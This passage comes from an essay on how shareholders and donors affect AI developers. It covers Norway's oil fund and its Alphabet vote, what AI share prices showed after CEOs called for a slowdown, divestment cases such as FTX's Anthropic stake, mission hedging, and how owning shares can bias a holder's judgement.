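Norway's oil fund faced a similar choice on a much larger scale. In November 2025 the country's parliament suspended its exclusion rules for the fund. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet because of their business with Israel.

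The fund held roughly 1% of the shares in listed companies worldwide. A 1% stake in Alphabet, which was worth about $4.4 trillion in June 2026, would have been worth about $44 billion. Parliament was therefore protecting a large part of the country's savings as well as the fund's influence.

Seven months later the fund used its votes. A proposal at Alphabet's annual meeting on 5 June 2026 asked the company to report on how governments might use its AI and cloud services for surveillance, censorship or targeting. Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reported that the fund would support it against management's wishes. More than 40 other investors also backed it. They were worried partly because Alphabet had dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. They also wanted to know whether Google could see what governments did with its technology.

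These investors together managed $1.15 trillion but held only $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares. That is about 0.05% of the company, which Nolan describes as less than 1%. A 1% stake would be twenty times as large, so losing Norway would have reduced support for the proposal far more than losing the whole coalition.

The proposal could not have passed without the support of Alphabet's founders, who control the vote. The investors told Nolan that they didn't expect to win. They hoped pressure would lead Alphabet to review its practices.

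The founders' votes also make the headline result of any Alphabet proposal misleading. If the founders cast 52% of the votes, all against, a proposal with 20% support overall has the support of about 42% of the other votes (20 out of 48). With 25% support overall, it has a majority of those votes. Managers can still ignore that majority, but it is harder to dismiss as the view of a few activists.

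If the old rules had made Norway's fund sell, the proposal would have lost one of its largest supporters, and the buyers might well have sided with management. The sale would then have moved votes to less cautious owners without changing the outcome. But the suspension also reduces the pressure on Alphabet, which no longer has to worry that the council's advice will lead the fund to sell.

### What share prices say about a slowdown

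In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development of AI's capabilities, as Sunil (2026) reported in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*, and the heads of other leading AI laboratories backed the idea. AI-linked shares fell in early Asian trading on Monday 14 September, according to Rappler's *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026). By the end of the day in New York, Nvidia had lost 3.3%, AMD 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). A fund that tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq lost 0.5%.

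Share prices reflect what traders expect to happen, so they don't show whether shareholders oppose a slowdown. A pension fund manager who would vote for slower AI development might still have sold Nvidia that morning, because slower development would mean fewer orders for chips.

The fall was also modest. If traders thought a slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by a third, a 3.3% fall means they had raised the probability of a slowdown by only 10 percentage points. Nvidia often moves by 2% or 3% in a day, so the main reason to attribute the drop to the news is that so many AI suppliers fell together after it.

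The 0.5% fall gives some idea of what a slowdown might cost shareholders. Someone with $500,000 in the Nasdaq fund lost $2,500. If the fall reflected a 10-point rise in the probability of a slowdown, a certain slowdown would cost them about $25,000. The similar investor in the DuPont example stood to lose only 19 cents. A slightly altruistic shareholder who would have voted for the clean choice there might therefore hesitate over AI, unless they thought the danger was very large. Owning an index fund instead of AI shares doesn't avoid this cost, because optimism about AI had been the main reason for the stock market's gains over the previous year, according to Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026).

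Two months later, investors paid more for Anthropic shares than the company had first asked, even though its chief executive wanted to slow down. They may have approved of that caution or assumed that no slowdown would happen. A shareholder vote on a specific delay would be better evidence of what they wanted than price movements.

### How much can a few cases prove?

Musk, Open Philanthropy and FTX are the only safety-minded funders in these histories who clearly gave up their position in an AI developer. Even if none of their departures made a developer less careful, departures in general could still do harm half the time, because three harmless ones in a row would then happen by chance one time in eight. Three cases are too few to show how often leaving does harm, even if we judge each one correctly.

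We can't be sure from these three cases how the funders' choices affected the developers. Nobody can observe an OpenAI in which Musk stayed, and he might have made it more reckless or kept it smaller. The cases also aren't independent, because they involve two developers, one founded by people who had left the other, and funders who knew many of the same people. We know a lot about these cases because of a lawsuit, a bankruptcy and a boardroom crisis. An investor who quietly persuaded a developer to delay a model would leave much less evidence.

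FTX's sale shows that a large stake can pass to a less cautious owner without any change of control. It is only one case, but it is enough to disprove the claim that such sales always transfer control.

### Using the gains to pay for safety work

Investors who can't influence a company may still want to hold its shares for the money. Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safer. He argues that his donations grow with his wealth, and that they are most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best. Some donors call this mission hedging.

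Suppose a donor has $1 million to invest. AI shares will rise tenfold if AI advances quickly, which is the more dangerous case, and halve if it advances slowly. Other shares will double either way. AI shares would leave the donor with $10 million in the dangerous case and $500,000 in the safer one, while other shares would leave $2 million in both. A donor who thinks safety work matters mainly in the dangerous case should prefer the AI shares, even if that case is fairly unlikely.

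The three foundations' shares had risen about fiftyfold by October 2026, according to Ellmen, so their $7.5 million had become roughly $375 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Ford and Omidyar have also joined an alliance of foundations that is committing $500 million to curb AI developers' influence. There is no evidence that their Anthropic gains are paying for it, but gains of that size could cover a large part of the $500 million.

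A developer may gain little from such a holding. Estimates for single companies suggest that holding $1 million of a listed company's shares raises its total market value by about $1 million. If the company later sells new shares worth 5% of its value, it would then raise about $50,000 more. An investor whose $1 million holding doubles can give away the $1 million gain. Even if only a tenth of that goes to useful safety work, that $100,000 is twice what the developer gained.

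This doesn't justify every investment in AI. The foundations' money went to FTX's creditors, while Tallinn's $124 million round paid for Anthropic's early work. Giving new money to a young developer needs a stronger defence, and the argument that someone else would have paid gets weaker as more people rely on it. If every safety-minded investor had refused in 2021, Anthropic might have found it harder to recruit researchers who cared about safety, even if venture capitalists had provided the same amount of money. Tallinn accepts that his decision can fairly be judged as a policy that others might follow.

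The investment gains also have to be available in time to fund useful grants. Tallinn says that being unable to sell shares in private companies severely limits his giving, and that his policy works badly if powerful AI comes very soon. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes many of his grants, increased its giving from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, but he couldn't simply sell his Anthropic shares to fund grants.

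A donor's paper wealth can also disappear, and a donor who plans to hold shares until they rise may go bankrupt first. Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Future Fund, had promised about $160 million in grants by September 2022. FTX collapsed two months later, and the fund's grantees lost money they had been counting on. FTX's Anthropic shares sold for $1.3 billion. They would have been worth around $67 billion if FTX had been able to hold them until they had risen fiftyfold.

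The largest promised gifts come from Anthropic's founders. At the IPO price, the 80% pledge that Fortune (2026) described would be worth more than $110 billion from their Anthropic shares alone. Not all of that money will go to AI safety. Some of it might be used to reduce risks that Anthropic itself creates, but the amount available depends on the company's success.

### How a stake can bias its holder

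Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for decades, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, and he worried that a stake would bias what he thought and said about the company.

There is good evidence that having a side can change how honest people read the facts. In an experiment in the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues asked pairs of people to settle a lawsuit, with one playing the injured motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same evidence. When they knew their roles before reading it, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Knowing their roles first seems to have affected how they interpreted the evidence.

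An AI researcher with $200,000 of AI shares could lose $100,000 if governments paused development. The researcher might sincerely conclude that a pause is impractical, without noticing that the potential loss made the arguments against it more persuasive. Putting the shares in a charitable fund removes the hope of personal profit, but someone who looks forward to giving the money away still has a reason to want it to grow.

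Personal ties can bias a funder, just as money can. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that two of its technical advisers worked there, that Karnofsky shared a house with them, and that he was engaged to the sister of one of them. Selling shares would not have removed those ties. Norway's suspension of its fund's exclusion rules may be an example of financial bias on a national scale. The fund had so much money in a few technology companies that applying the rules to them had become very expensive. Suspending the rules was also a reasonable response to that cost, and it is hard for outsiders to tell bias from reasonable judgment.

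The danger is greater when the stake makes up more of the holder's wealth. If both stakes rose fiftyfold, Ford's $5 million would become $250 million, under 2% of its $16 billion endowment. Nathan Cummings's $1 million would become $50 million, about 11% of its 2018 endowment of $450 million. Even a small stake may be too much for someone who advises governments on AI or judges whether a model is safe, because others have to trust their judgement. Holding a stake is less of a problem for a donor who gives no such advice.

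Moskovitz reportedly moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit in 2025, partly to answer concerns about his motives. Another precaution is for funders to decide, before their shares become valuable, what would justify selling them. All three foundations told ImpactAlpha in 2024 that they would sell if Anthropic failed to live up to its stated values. That promise was easy to make when $7.5 million was at stake. The shares are now worth hundreds of millions, and to keep the promise the foundations would need to have agreed on which broken commitment would require them to sell.
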